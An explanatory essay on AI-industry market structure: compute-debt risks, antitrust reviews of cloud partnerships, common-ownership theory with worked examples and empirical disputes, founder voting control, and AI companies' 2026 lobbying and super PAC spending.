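Anthropic's data centre commitments total $895.4 billion through 2045, while it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and credit lines at the end of September 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five compute deals with the largest stated values would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver, more than twice the company's annualized second-quarter revenue. Anthropic can afford this if its revenue keeps growing quickly. Before that growth accelerated, Amodei warned that Anthropic could go out of business if his estimates were even slightly wrong.

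In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) warns that a crash like that of the American railroads could let the dominant AI companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Several large railroads went bankrupt after the panic of 1893, and financiers such as J.P. Morgan combined many of them into bigger systems, which left the still-useful track with fewer owners.

The contracts give some reason to expect a similar pattern in AI. A struggling developer would have to keep paying for compute it didn't use, and it could save cash only by giving suppliers more notes and eventually more shares. Companies with other profitable businesses could wait, then buy its models, staff and leases cheaply. A separate article in Mint predicts that so many companies are building that only two or three will succeed.

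But a bust could also weaken the strongest companies. Microsoft would lose one of its biggest customers if OpenAI failed, Amazon and Google would have to write down huge gains on their Anthropic shares, and Broadcom might have to pay out on its guarantee. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School points out that supplier guarantees can lower the risk for each lender while concentrating it in the financial system. A glut of second-hand chips would also help newcomers. TPUs would probably be less useful to newcomers than Nvidia's chips, as Andrew Giudici of the rating agency KBRA notes, because fewer customers have software that runs on TPUs.

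Which companies acquired the others would depend on which still had cash. By the autumn of 2026, the four largest hyperscalers were already spending nearly all of the cash their businesses generated, so even they might not be able to buy everything for sale.

### What competition authorities have done

In 2024 and early 2025, competition authorities looked closely at these partnerships and left them in place. The FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to provide information in January 2024. A year later, FTC staff published a report describing contracts that gave the cloud companies a share of revenue, some rights to be consulted, and a promise that the AI developers would spend much of the invested money on their cloud services. The staff warned that such deals could limit other developers' access to compute and skilled staff, make it expensive to change clouds, and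 give cloud companies sensitive information about competitors. They did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it issued the order, said in November 2026 that the stakes in Anthropic create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviewed several partnerships under its merger rules. In 2024 it decided that it could not investigate Amazon's investment in Anthropic further because Anthropic's British business was too small. It also decided that year that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025 it found that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained outright control. The CMA treated Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff as a merger, then cleared it. The European Commission also concluded in 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control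 of OpenAI.

The decisions about Google's stake in Anthropic and Microsoft's in OpenAI depended on whether the investor had influence or control. A non-voting stake gives little of either, so an investor can collect much of the profit and secure ten years of purchases without meeting the test. American law is broader on paper. The Clayton Act covers the purchase of any part of a company's shares if it may substantially lessen competition, though it exempts shares that the buyer holds only as an investment and does not use to reduce competition. A court would have to decide whether a shareholder that also has a $110 billion contract to supply the company holds its shares only as an investment.

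Authorities can also regulate a powerful company's conduct without waiting for a merger. In October 2025 the CMA gave Google "strategic market status" in search and search advertising. This status covers Google's AI-generated search summaries and lets the CMA impose rules on its conduct in those markets, but it does not cover Google's dealings with Anthropic. The FTC's 2026 investigation of AI developers is about safety and does not cover those dealings either. It is easy to mistake for a competition case because Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reported a new stage of it on the day Anthropic published its filing.

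Each available remedy would deal with one part of the problem. Strict limits on who may see a customer's data could stop a cloud company from using Claude's prices to help its own sales team. A ban on exclusive contracts would let developers change suppliers, provided another supplier has capacity to spare. If an authority made Amazon and Google sell their shares in Anthropic, they would no longer profit as owners, but Anthropic would still owe them at least $231 billion for compute. Merger review could stop the largest companies from buying failed developers after a bust, but an authority would find it hard to block a sale if there were no other buyer and the developer might otherwise close.

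## Shared shareholders and weaker competition

Competing AI companies can have interests in common without any contract, because the same investors own shares in several of them. Economists call this common ownership. Three American fund managers, Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street, together hold about 21 percent of Nvidia and 18 percent of Meta, mostly for savers who wanted a cheap fund that tracks the stock market. A company that serves its shareholders has less reason to go after a competitor's customers if those shareholders also own shares in the competitor.

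If shared shareholders weaken competition, they do so without anyone planning it. Savers want low fees, and fund managers copy an index. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) would not show the effect because it is calculated only from market shares. Economists have argued for about a decade over whether the effect is real.

### The weight on a rival's profit

In 1984 the economist Julio Rotemberg proposed that a firm with diversified shareholders would try to maximise the profits of their whole portfolios instead of its own profit alone. O'Brien and Salop adapted the idea in 2000 to account for who controls the firm. *Common Ownership in America* (Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson, 2021) uses the resulting formula to calculate how much weight a firm would give another firm's profits relative to its own.

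Suppose shareholder s has a fraction vₛ of the votes in firm 1 and a right to a fraction aₛ of its profit, and also owns a fraction bₛ of firm 2. The shareholder's income from the two firms is aₛπ₁ + bₛπ₂, where π₁ and π₂ are their profits. The manager of firm 1 adds up these incomes, multiplying each by that shareholder's votes. Dividing the total by Σvₛaₛ leaves π₁ + λπ₂, where

λ = Σvₛbₛ / Σvₛaₛ.

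If λ is 0, the manager ignores the rival's profit. If λ is 1, a dollar earned by the rival counts as much as a dollar earned by firm 1, as it would after a merger.

For example, suppose one fund holds 10 percent of each of two firms. Each firm also has one other shareholder with 10 percent, who owns nothing in the rival, and many small investors hold the rest. With one vote per share, the fund contributes 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 to the top of the formula. The bottom is 0.01 for the fund plus 0.01 for the other large shareholder, so λ is 0.5. The small investors add almost nothing because the product of two tiny fractions is close to zero.

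The effect on prices depends on how the firms compete. In the market used earlier to show how fixed costs limit the number of firms, the price is P = 100 − Q and each unit costs 10. Firm 1 chooses its output q₁ to maximise (90 − q₁ − q₂)(q₁ + λq₂). Selling one more unit lowers the price of everything both firms sell, and the manager now counts a fraction λ of the rival's loss as well as the firm's own. The best choice satisfies 90 − 2q₁ − (1 + λ)q₂ = 0. Since the firms are identical, each produces 90/(3 + λ).

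| Shareholders | λ | Output per firm | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody owns both firms | 0 | 30 | 40 |
| The fund has 10%; a founder with 10% has half the votes | 0.17 | 28.4 | 43.2 |
| The fund and one other shareholder have 10% each | 0.5 | 25.7 | 48.6 |
| The fund is the only large shareholder | 1 | 22.5 | 55 |

A price of 55 is what a monopolist would charge, even though every row still has two firms with half the market each and an HHI of 5,000. Nobody gives an order in any of these cases, and the fund and the two managers don't have to contact each other.

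The second row changes only the votes. If each firm's founder holds half the votes with the same 10 percent stake, and the fund keeps a tenth of the votes, the bottom of the formula rises to 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06 and λ falls to about 0.17. This case matters because several leading AI companies have founders with extra votes.

The formula also gives some strange results. The third row becomes the fourth if the other large shareholders sell to small investors, even if the fund buys nothing. Backus and colleagues show that even a stake of 1 percent can produce a λ of 1 if every other shareholder is small. If the fund instead owned 1 percent of firm 1 and 2 percent of firm 2, λ would be 2 and firm 1's manager should want to give money to firm 2. Taken literally, the formula implies that more than a tenth of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, were doing something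 like this in 2017. Backus and colleagues call that implausibly strong and suspect that shareholders' wishes only partly reach managers.

The weakest assumption is that a shareholder's influence is proportional to its votes. Backus and colleagues know of no model of shareholder voting that produces this result.

### The dispute over air fares

The first well-known test, *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2018), studied airlines. It used a modified HHI that adds λ times the product of the two market shares for every ordered pair of firms. In the two-firm example, the index is 5,000 + 5,000λ, so it rises to 7,500 when λ is 0.5.

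For US airlines, common ownership added about 2,000 points to the index, ten times the 200-point increase that antitrust authorities then presumed would enhance market power.

Azar and colleagues compared changes in the modified index with changes in fares on each route, which removes the effect of lasting differences between routes, such as distance. They found that fares rose where common ownership rose, and estimated the effect at roughly 3 to 7 percent on an average route.

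This correlation could also arise if investors bought airline shares because they expected higher fares. Azar and colleagues therefore also looked only at ownership changes caused by BlackRock's 2009 takeover of Barclays Global Investors, another large fund manager, and still found the correlation. The takeover put two collections of airline shares under one manager, and BlackRock is very unlikely to have done this because of fares between two particular cities.

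In *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry*, Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) separated the components of the modified index and found that the correlation came from market shares rather than from ownership and control. The index multiplies ownership by market shares, which move with prices for many reasons. For example, an airline that becomes more popular on a route may gain passengers and raise its fares at the same time, whoever owns it.

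Azar and colleagues replied in *A Refutation of 'Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects'* that this separation had failed. Dennis and colleagues had relied on a placebo measure that they said kept market shares fixed. According to the reply, the placebo is strongly and negatively correlated with market shares. This correlation arises mechanically because the data are an unbalanced panel, in which some observations are missing in some periods.

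If the reply is right, the critics lose their main evidence, but that doesn't prove the original result. A measure that mixes ownership with market shares will always be open to this dispute. Backus and colleagues make the related complaint that reducing each market to one number discards the differences between pairs of firms. Those differences are useful for testing the theory, which often predicts that firm A gives much more weight to firm B's profits than B gives to A's.

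### More overlap without matching price rises

Backus and colleagues calculated λ for every pair of firms in the S&P 500 from 1980 to 2017, leaving out companies with special voting shares. The average rose from just over 0.2 to almost 0.7. For the years since 2000, they took shareholdings from investment managers' quarterly filings because the usual commercial database had gaps large enough to change the result.

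The main cause of this was indexing in general, as investors of all kinds came to hold portfolios that resembled the whole market. The growth of the three big fund managers explains less of it. Their combined stake in an average S&P 500 company rose from about 6 percent in 2000 to 21 percent in 2017, but λ had already reached 0.5 by 1999. This evidence fits emergent concentration better than an explanation based on three powerful firms.

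These weights describe incentives, so Backus and colleagues also simulated how prices would change if managers acted on them. They modeled eight identical firms, with markups set to 21 percent over cost in 1980, and used the average λ for each year. The simulated markup reached 56 percent by 2017, close to the 61 percent that De Loecker and colleagues estimated for American firms. But estimated markups rose substantially in the 1980s, while most of the simulated increase came after 2010, so common ownership can't explain most of the rise. It could still have had a smaller effect, or one confined to some industries.

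In the simulation, profits more than tripled between 1980 and 2017 when all eight firms shared owners, but rose by only about 70 percent when one of the eight had an owner with no stake in the others. The independent firm kept its prices low, so the rest could not raise theirs far without losing customers to it.

### Managers' pay as a channel

Fund managers rarely tell a company what to charge, so shared ownership must affect prices in some other way, if it does so at all. Antón, Ederer and colleagues (2023), in *Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives*, propose that it works through executive pay. A chief executive whose pay rises steeply with the company's performance has a strong reason to cut costs, which lets the company lower its prices and take business from rivals. An investor who owns shares only in that company wants this, but one who also owns shares in its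 rivals gains less from it and has less reason to insist on that kind of pay.

Antón and colleagues tested this with panel regressions, which follow many firms over several years. They also used a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes in pay at firms where common ownership increased with changes at similar firms where it did not. In both tests, managers' rewards depended less on performance at firms with more common ownership.

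This is a plausible way for λ to affect a business without investors giving managers instructions. Investors only have to be less demanding about managers' pay, and the managers then compete a little less hard. However, a link between ownership and pay does not show that customers paid more. Shareholders may also accept a flat contract for other reasons, such as not wanting a manager to take large risks.

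### Two studies from 2026

One way to avoid the problem with market shares is to estimate λ from firms' behavior. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) does this for batteries that sell electricity to the grid. The batteries have different owners, but many use the same bidding software, such as Tesla's Autobidder or Fluence's Mosaic. The study estimates the weight on the other batteries' profits that would best explain each battery's bids.

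Where a software provider served between 20 and 70 percent of the market, the estimated weight was above 0.75 and mostly 1, which is the value for a merged firm. The confidence intervals in that range excluded zero, but outside it the estimates were too imprecise to tell us much. The study found no such effect in the separate markets for services that keep the grid's frequency stable, so shared software does not always have this effect.

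The result suggests that firms with separate owners can end up bidding as if they had merged. It is not evidence for the airline theory, because these batteries have a common supplier but no common shareholder. Competing shops or landlords could also end up acting as if they had merged if they let one company's AI model set their prices, and an index of common ownership would not detect it.

The other study, *Characteristics Design* (2026), is theoretical. It points out that firms can soften competition by making their products less alike as well as by selling less. In a model that allows for this, common ownership may increase or reduce output and welfare. An AI developer that shared shareholders with a competitor might specialise in coding and leave consumer chatbots to the competitor. Customers would face less competition in each field but might get better products, and a study of prices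 alone would miss any such improvement.

### Who holds the shares of AI companies

No published study has measured whether common ownership changes prices, investment or research at AI companies. Shareholdings in these companies are easier to establish. The figures for Nvidia come from Investing.com's page *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA)*, and those for Meta come from RankRed's *Who Owns Meta in 2026?* (2026).

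| | Vanguard | BlackRock | State Street | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, share of stock | 9.3% | 8.0% | 4.1% | 21.4% |
| Meta, share of stock | 7.8% | 6.7% | 3.5% | 18.0% |
| Meta, share of votes (calculated) | 3.6% | 3.1% | 1.6% | 8.2% |

RankRed is a secondary source, but its figures are consistent with Meta's own. It lists Mark Zuckerberg as holding 342.6 million Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. The attendance that Meta (2026) reported for its shareholder meeting in May implies that all its shares together carry about 5.62 billion votes. Zuckerberg's Class B shares therefore carry 61 percent of the votes, which is the figure that RankRed and shareholder groups give. The last row of the table also uses the 5.62 billion total.

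The three managers' stakes in Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon are probably similar, because a fund that weights companies by market value owns about the same percentage of each. Many indexes leave out shares that a founder is unlikely to sell, which may be why the Meta figures are lower than those for Nvidia.

It is harder to say who votes these shares. PortfolioSavvy's *VANGUARD GROUP INC* (2026) summarises a filing in which Vanguard reported holding 2.27 billion Nvidia shares at the end of 2025 but having voting power over only 240 million, about 11 percent. The individual funds can hold the votes for the other 89 percent. The filing doesn't show whether those funds act together, so anyone calculating λ has to decide that separately.

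Anyone has been able to buy shares in Anthropic since it listed on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the company could become eligible for the Nasdaq-100 index, and so for the funds that track it, after 15 trading days, around 10 December. OpenAI was still a private company when Anthropic listed.

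Anthropic's entry into an index might allow a direct test. Boller and Scott Morton, whose work Backus and colleagues cite, studied how a company's share price changes when a competitor joins the S&P 500. Index funds that already hold the company then buy the competitor too, so if investors expect this to weaken competition, the company's share price should rise. Boller and Scott Morton found returns consistent with this. One listing would be weak evidence, though, because many other things move AI shares in the same week.

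Private companies can also have common owners. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation* (2025) reported that when Anthropic raised $13 billion in September 2025, the fund manager Fidelity was one of the leading investors and BlackRock-affiliated funds took part. Fidelity also owns 3.7 percent of Nvidia and 4.8 percent of Meta. Index funds hold some of Anthropic indirectly through Amazon's and Google's stakes in it.

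### Founders who can outvote the funds

Founder control considerably weakens the theory at Meta. Zuckerberg owns only about 13 percent of the stock, but he can decide any shareholder vote alone. If only he and the three fund managers are counted, the formula gives Nvidia's profit a λ of about 0.07 in Meta's decisions, compared with about 0.48 if each share had one vote. The result would be about the same for any listed competitor in which the funds had similar stakes.

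Nvidia's shares carry no such privilege. If only the three fund managers are counted, the theory predicts that Nvidia should give Meta's profit a weight of about 0.84, or somewhat less if the shares of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, are included. It predicts that Meta should give Nvidia's profit almost no weight, even though the two companies have the same large investors.

This difference can favour a company whose founder is in charge. Suppose that in the two-firm example firm 1 has a λ of 0.5, while firm 2's founder has nearly all the votes and ignores firm 1's profits. Firm 2 then produces 36 units, twice as many as firm 1's 18, and customers pay 46, which is still more than 40.

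Anthropic's seven founders together have nearly the same percentages of votes and stock as Zuckerberg has at Meta. The Class F share carries 50.1 percent of the votes, and each continuing founder has one vote on how to use it. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each also has about 1.6 percent of the votes through ordinary shares, which brings their total to about 61 percent. Their 1.67 billion shares are roughly 13 percent of Anthropic's stock, if the offering price of $83 valued all outstanding shares at $1.1 trillion.

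Anthropic's board is less like Meta's. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects four of the seven directors, has no right to Anthropic's profit, so it adds nothing to the top or the bottom of the formula. If it alone controlled the company, λ would be zero divided by zero. The theory only describes managers who serve investors. A director whom the trust chose for expertise in AI safety might, for reasons unrelated to index funds, want Anthropic to compete less hard on release dates.

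The trust's power is open to question. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if they have the employees' support, and thinks it serves good governance more than AI safety. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the Class F share disappears once most of the founders have left. The votes of ordinary shareholders, including index funds, would then count for more.

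OpenAI's structure gives investors even less control. Its nonprofit foundation appoints the directors of the business, although outside investors and employees own most of the shares. SpaceX, which owns the former xAI, listed in June 2026, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* notes that the offering concentrated power with Elon Musk. Alphabet's founders also have shares with extra votes, and Backus and colleagues left both Alphabet and Facebook, now Meta, out of their calculations because of such shares.

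Most of the leading developers therefore have someone in charge whom the index funds can't outvote. Common ownership could matter more at Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon, which sell chips and cloud services to all of these developers.

### What an index fund stands to gain

Fund managers earn very little from making the companies they hold more profitable. BlackRock's stake in Nvidia was worth about $385 billion when Investing.com listed it. If softer competition raised the stake's value by 1 percent, BlackRock's clients would gain $3.85 billion. With an annual fee of 0.05 percent, BlackRock would earn an extra $1.9 million a year. Competing funds that track the same index would gain as well, so the increase would not attract customers to BlackRock. Fund managers are therefore unlikely to campaign actively against price competition, especially given the legal risks.

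The objection is weaker against the pay channel, where investors do harm by failing to push for competition. A fund with little to gain from a company's success may well not push.

A fund that owns the whole market owns shares in both Nvidia and its customers. If Nvidia raises its prices, the fund gains as a shareholder in Nvidia and loses as a shareholder in Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which buy the chips. It loses again if they build fewer data centres as a result. The fund also owns shares in most of the banks, hospitals and retailers that pay for AI services. A company manager who served such a fund's interests might charge less than one who considered only the company's own profit. Economists have usually measured shared ownership within an industry and ignored shared ownership between industries, so they may have overestimated the harm from shared ownership.

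This argument is stronger for chips than for consumer products. When people pay for a chatbot themselves, no company in the portfolio bears the cost of the higher price.

### Limits on holdings and changes to voting

In 2017, Eric Posner, Fiona Scott Morton and Glen Weyl proposed limiting investors' shareholdings in concentrated industries. An investor could hold any amount of one competitor, or shares in several competitors totaling no more than 1 percent of the industry. Index funds that stayed out of corporate governance altogether would be exempt.

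In the worked example, reducing the fund's stakes from 10 percent to 1 percent cuts λ from 0.5 to about 0.01 and lowers the price from 48.6 to 40.2. But this works only because each firm has another large shareholder who wants it to compete. If all the other shareholders are small, a fund with 1 percent of each firm still produces a λ of 1. A limit on holdings would therefore have the most effect in companies with a large independent owner, where the problem is already smaller.

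The limit would be awkward to apply to AI. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia compete in some AI markets and supply one another in others, so a regulator would have to decide which of them form one industry. A fund that could hold only one of them would give its savers much less diversification. Vanguard would also have to sell about $400 billion of Nvidia shares to get its stake down to 1 percent.

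Splitting up the fund managers would be simpler but would achieve less. Backus and colleagues calculated what would have happened in 2017 if BlackRock and Vanguard had each become two firms with identical portfolios. The average λ would have fallen from about 0.7 to 0.62, because the four new firms would still hold shares across the market. Vanguard may be splitting itself up voluntarily. Equibles lists Vanguard Capital Management separately in June 2026, with 6.4 percent of Nvidia. If Vanguard's parts vote independently, they would count as smaller shareholders in the formula.

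Taking away the two managers' votes reduced λ more, to about 0.46. This resembles the exemption for passive funds in the 2017 proposal. But large shareholders also restrain bad executives. If index funds stopped voting, executives would have fewer shareholders to answer to, and the remaining investors might be too small or too impatient to replace them.

Fund managers can instead pass the votes to the people whose money they invest, and the large ones have started to offer this for some funds. If 10 percent of a firm's votes were spread over a million savers, each saver would have almost no weight in the formula, and λ would fall to near zero. But most savers won't study hundreds of ballots, and many would choose a ready-made voting policy. Suppose that investors who hold half of the fund by value choose the same policy. They then act like one shareholder with 5 percent of both firms, which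 gives a λ of 0.2 and a price of 43.75. Passing on the votes would then remove more than half of the price increase. It would remove less if nearly everyone picked the default policy.

Changing who owns the fund would not help by itself. A public wealth fund with shares in every AI company would also be a common owner, so the same concern would apply unless the fund gave up its votes or had instructions to favour competition.

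Efforts to make companies more accountable to shareholders could make the problem worse. Investors have asked Meta for one vote per share, in a proposal that PRI, a network of investors, published as *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. On the figures above, equal votes would raise the weight that Meta should give Nvidia's profit from about 0.07 to 0.48, although supporters have a good case that one person shouldn't be able to outvote everyone else. A similar proposal was on the ballot in May 2026. Meta's board opposed it in the *Proxy Statement* (2026), saying that the present structure lets the company focus on the long term. The proposal couldn't pass without Zuckerberg's agreement, because Class B shares had 66 percent of the votes at the meeting and he owns nearly all of them, according to ICCR (2026), a coalition of investors.

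## How common interests become political influence

Companies with no shareholders in common can still want the same law, and legislators often hear far more from them than from the people it would hurt. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A small group usually acts when each member has a lot at stake, while a large group whose members each have little at stake usually doesn't.

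Suppose a rule would shift $1 billion from the public to five AI companies, perhaps by moving some of their electricity costs onto household bills. Each company would gain $200 million, while the country's 333 million residents would lose about $3 each. One company could spend $50 million lobbying for the rule, with no help from the other four, and still come out $150 million ahead if it passed. A resident who spent a day opposing it would save $3 at most, and one more letter to Congress would hardly change the outcome.

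The five companies don't have to agree on anything or even talk, because one company willing to lobby is enough. They could also lobby together, since American antitrust law generally lets competitors petition the government jointly. But if one company pays for the lobbying, the others still get their $200 million, so each would prefer that another company paid. Olson expected the largest member of such a group to bear much of the cost because it has the most to gain.

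The number of companies matters a lot. With 30 equal companies, each would gain only $33 million, so none would spend $50 million on its own. ProMarket, summarising work by the economist Luigi Zingales, similarly explains that small firms in competitive markets rarely lobby because the cost tends to exceed their share of the benefit. Concentration can therefore make an industry more politically effective even if its total profits stay the same. The size of the harm matters much less. If the rule cost residents $6 each, for a total of twice what the companies gained, opposing it still wouldn't be worth a day of anyone's time.

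Lobbying can fail, so in this example the $50 million is well spent only if it raises the chance of getting the rule by more than 25 percentage points. Opposition forms more easily where the costs fall on a few people. Someone who lives beside a planned data centre may lose far more than $3 to noise or a lower house price. By the November 2026 midterm elections, 43 cities had voted to restrict data centres, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

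### How market power and political power feed each other

In *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*, Zingales (2017) describes a "Medici vicious circle", named after the family that ruled Florence, in which a company uses money to get political power, then uses that power to make more money. Firms in highly competitive markets have little profit to spend on influence and little to protect. Market power gives a company more to spend and more to lose, because a government can regulate a monopolist's profits away or break the company up.

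Most of this influence costs little. Google spent $16 million on lobbying in 2014, which was 0.02 percent of its revenue. One explanation, from Olson, is that companies can win cheaply when no organised group opposes them. Another is that companies can offer officials other things, such as future jobs. An official will value the prospect of a job more if the company is likely to be rich in ten years, so a dominant company can persuade officials without paying them. In Zingales' example, a US Treasury secretary worked to change a law that stood in the way of Citigroup's merger with an insurer. Citigroup hired him about three months after he left office, at $15 million a year.

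The statistical evidence for the loop is suggestive. Zingales cites a finding that regulators were 44.7 percent less likely to start enforcement actions against banks that lobbied. He also cites evidence that companies' share prices rose an extra 1 percent in the two months after their executives visited the White House. But banks that lobby may differ from other banks in ways that regulators like, and executives may be invited when their companies are already doing well.

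The process can end in regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Critics see an example in a 2025 merger between two technology companies, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Juniper Networks. *The Second Gilded Age Is Resembling the First* (Dayen, 2025) relays a journalist's account that lobbyists persuaded senior Justice Department officials to overrule their own antitrust staff and accept a weak settlement. The department later fired staff who had objected. If the account is right, merger review is a less dependable defence against concentration than the law suggests.

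AIER, an American free-market research institute, objects that Zingales neglects the possibility of governments controlling corporations. But he does worry about states strong enough to seize what firms earn, so he wants business to keep a political voice. The loop he describes is a tendency that courts, the press, campaign finance rules and prosecutors can interrupt.

### When governments depend on their suppliers

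A company can also gain influence over a government just by selling something the government needs. Akimitsu traces this idea to Albert Hirschman, who argued in 1945 that a large state can turn a smaller partner's dependence on trade into political power. The dependence has to be unequal, because if a ministry and its supplier would suffer equally from ending their relationship, neither has much power over the other.

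The East India Company benefited from this kind of dependence for generations. It began in 1600 with a 15-year monopoly on trade. When Parliament later tried to introduce a competitor, the company's shareholders bought into the rival and forced a merger. The company then lent the Treasury £3.2 million, and the government renewed the monopoly. Further lobbying and bribes helped the last part of the monopoly survive until 1833.

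AI companies have government contracts, but the known amounts are modest. OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon in 2025 worth up to $200 million, Mukunda notes in a Bloomberg column. OpenAI paid Microsoft more than that in an average week in the year to June 2026. The contract may be worth more as an endorsement. Tony Samp, who lobbies for OpenAI, told the Financial Times that the US government is a huge potential customer and also "a public validator of new technology approaches" (PYMNTS, *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC*, 2025).

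So far the US government has been quite willing to confront one of these suppliers. The Pentagon broke with Anthropic after the company refused to let its models run fully autonomous weapons. In June 2026 the government stopped the launch of Anthropic's Fable model because of cybersecurity concerns. Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026) reports that the government used export controls to stop the launch. But these cases are weak evidence about dependence, because other developers could supply similar models. A government might hesitate much longer before confronting Nvidia.

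Dependence on growth could be harder to escape. Spending on AI data centres made up about a quarter of US economic growth in the first half of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *How the American oligarchy went hyperscale* (2026). If the economy grows by 2 percent a year, that is half a percentage point, enough for a government to notice if building stopped before an election. Local dependence can be even greater. Zingales points out that a town's main employer has political influence even if it faces strong competition elsewhere. A county that gets much of its tax revenue from one data centre is similarly dependent, although the 43 cities were evidently willing to give up some revenue.

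Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026) describes the European Union as a leader in regulating digital markets but heavily dependent on foreign companies for AI infrastructure. A European regulator might have to weigh fining a supplier against the risk that the supplier withdraws a service. A threat to withdraw is credible only if the supplier can do without its European customers.

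Some legislators also have a personal financial stake in AI. Common Dreams' *Wanted* cites an analysis of financial disclosures in which 106 members of Congress, about one in five, reported household investments in AI-related companies. Of these, 44 sat on committees that deal with AI. Some of them would lose money if Congress passed a rule that hurt AI companies. The investments don't prove that anyone voted for personal gain, since many are in large companies that millions of savers also own.

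### What the companies spend on lobbying

Nvidia spent $2.15 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each a company record. These figures total $5.79 million and come from the companies' filings, as reported in Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The $7.5 million in the headline comes from the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting, since Nvidia reports under a tax-law definition of lobbying, while Anthropic and OpenAI use the definition in the lobbying law.

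Lobbying spending by the newer AI companies has grown fast from a low base. Anthropic, which had just registered to lobby, spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of 2023, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). Three years later it was spending about 40 times as much. But this growth only brought the newer companies level with the older ones. Microsoft has spent at least $2 million in every quarter since 2021, and Google regularly spends more than $3 million, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026).

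These are tiny sums for such large companies. Anthropic spent $3.53 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, about 0.02 percent of its $16.3 billion revenue. Google spent about the same proportion in 2014. This fits the view that influence is cheap, but companies could also be spending little because they know lobbying achieves little.

Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) warns that the amount a company spends on lobbying doesn't show whether it changed any decision. Filings also list bills without showing whether the company supports them, as with Anthropic's lobbying on the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would make data centre developers pay electricity costs that now fall on households.

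The industry has also lost important fights, including its attempt to persuade Congress to forbid states from regulating AI. It faces other lobbyists in Washington, where more than 500 organisations lobbied on AI in the first half of 2025. Record companies, for instance, have their own lobbyists and a strong interest in what AI developers may copy. Olson's residents are most exposed where no organised group shares their interest.

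### Election money and the New York 12th district

Two rival networks of super PACs spent heavily on the 2026 congressional elections. A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited money as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future opposes most state regulation of AI and wants a light national framework, while Public First wants stricter rules. The figures below come mainly from a Bloomberg report, carried by NDTV Profit, that is based partly on the groups' own numbers.

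| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent funders | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI president Greg Brockman | Anthropic; Dario Amodei |
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |

Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) found that Anthropic had supplied half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action, part of the Public First network. Both networks have few donors, most of whom have large investments in AI.

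Leading the Future's higher success rate is a poor measure of its influence because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which relays a WIRED report. In South Carolina, two industry-backed committees spent $4.8 million on a Republican senator who lost a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Both networks concentrated on primaries, where fewer people vote and many candidates are unknown. They spent $50.7 million on primaries, according to an analysis by The Intercept cited in HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). Only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested general elections.

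The most expensive fight was the June 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan. One candidate, the state legislator Alex Bores, had sponsored the RAISE Act. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) describes the bill as requiring AI developers to publish safety plans and disclose major incidents, and as banning the release of high-risk models. Leading the Future named Bores as its first target and spent about $8.15 million against him. Groups with technology donors, including Public First, spent $19.4 million supporting him, according to The Verge Today (2026). Bores lost to Micah Lasher, 35 percent to 39 percent.

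The side with more AI money lost, so AI money alone does not explain the result. Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026) reports that Lasher also had the support of the retiring congressman and the governor, and that the former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million to help him. Any of these could have decided a race won by four points. The industry did not get a friendlier congressman either. Lasher had co-sponsored the AI safety bill in the state legislature, and Fortune (2026) quotes him telling the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

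The more important effect may be on politicians who were not in the race. Mukunda argues that every American politician now knows the industry will spend millions against someone it dislikes, so fear can deter opposition even when the money fails to defeat a candidate. This is plausible but hard to measure, because it would show up as bills that nobody introduces. One could compare how often legislators in safe and vulnerable seats sponsored AI bills before and after the primary.

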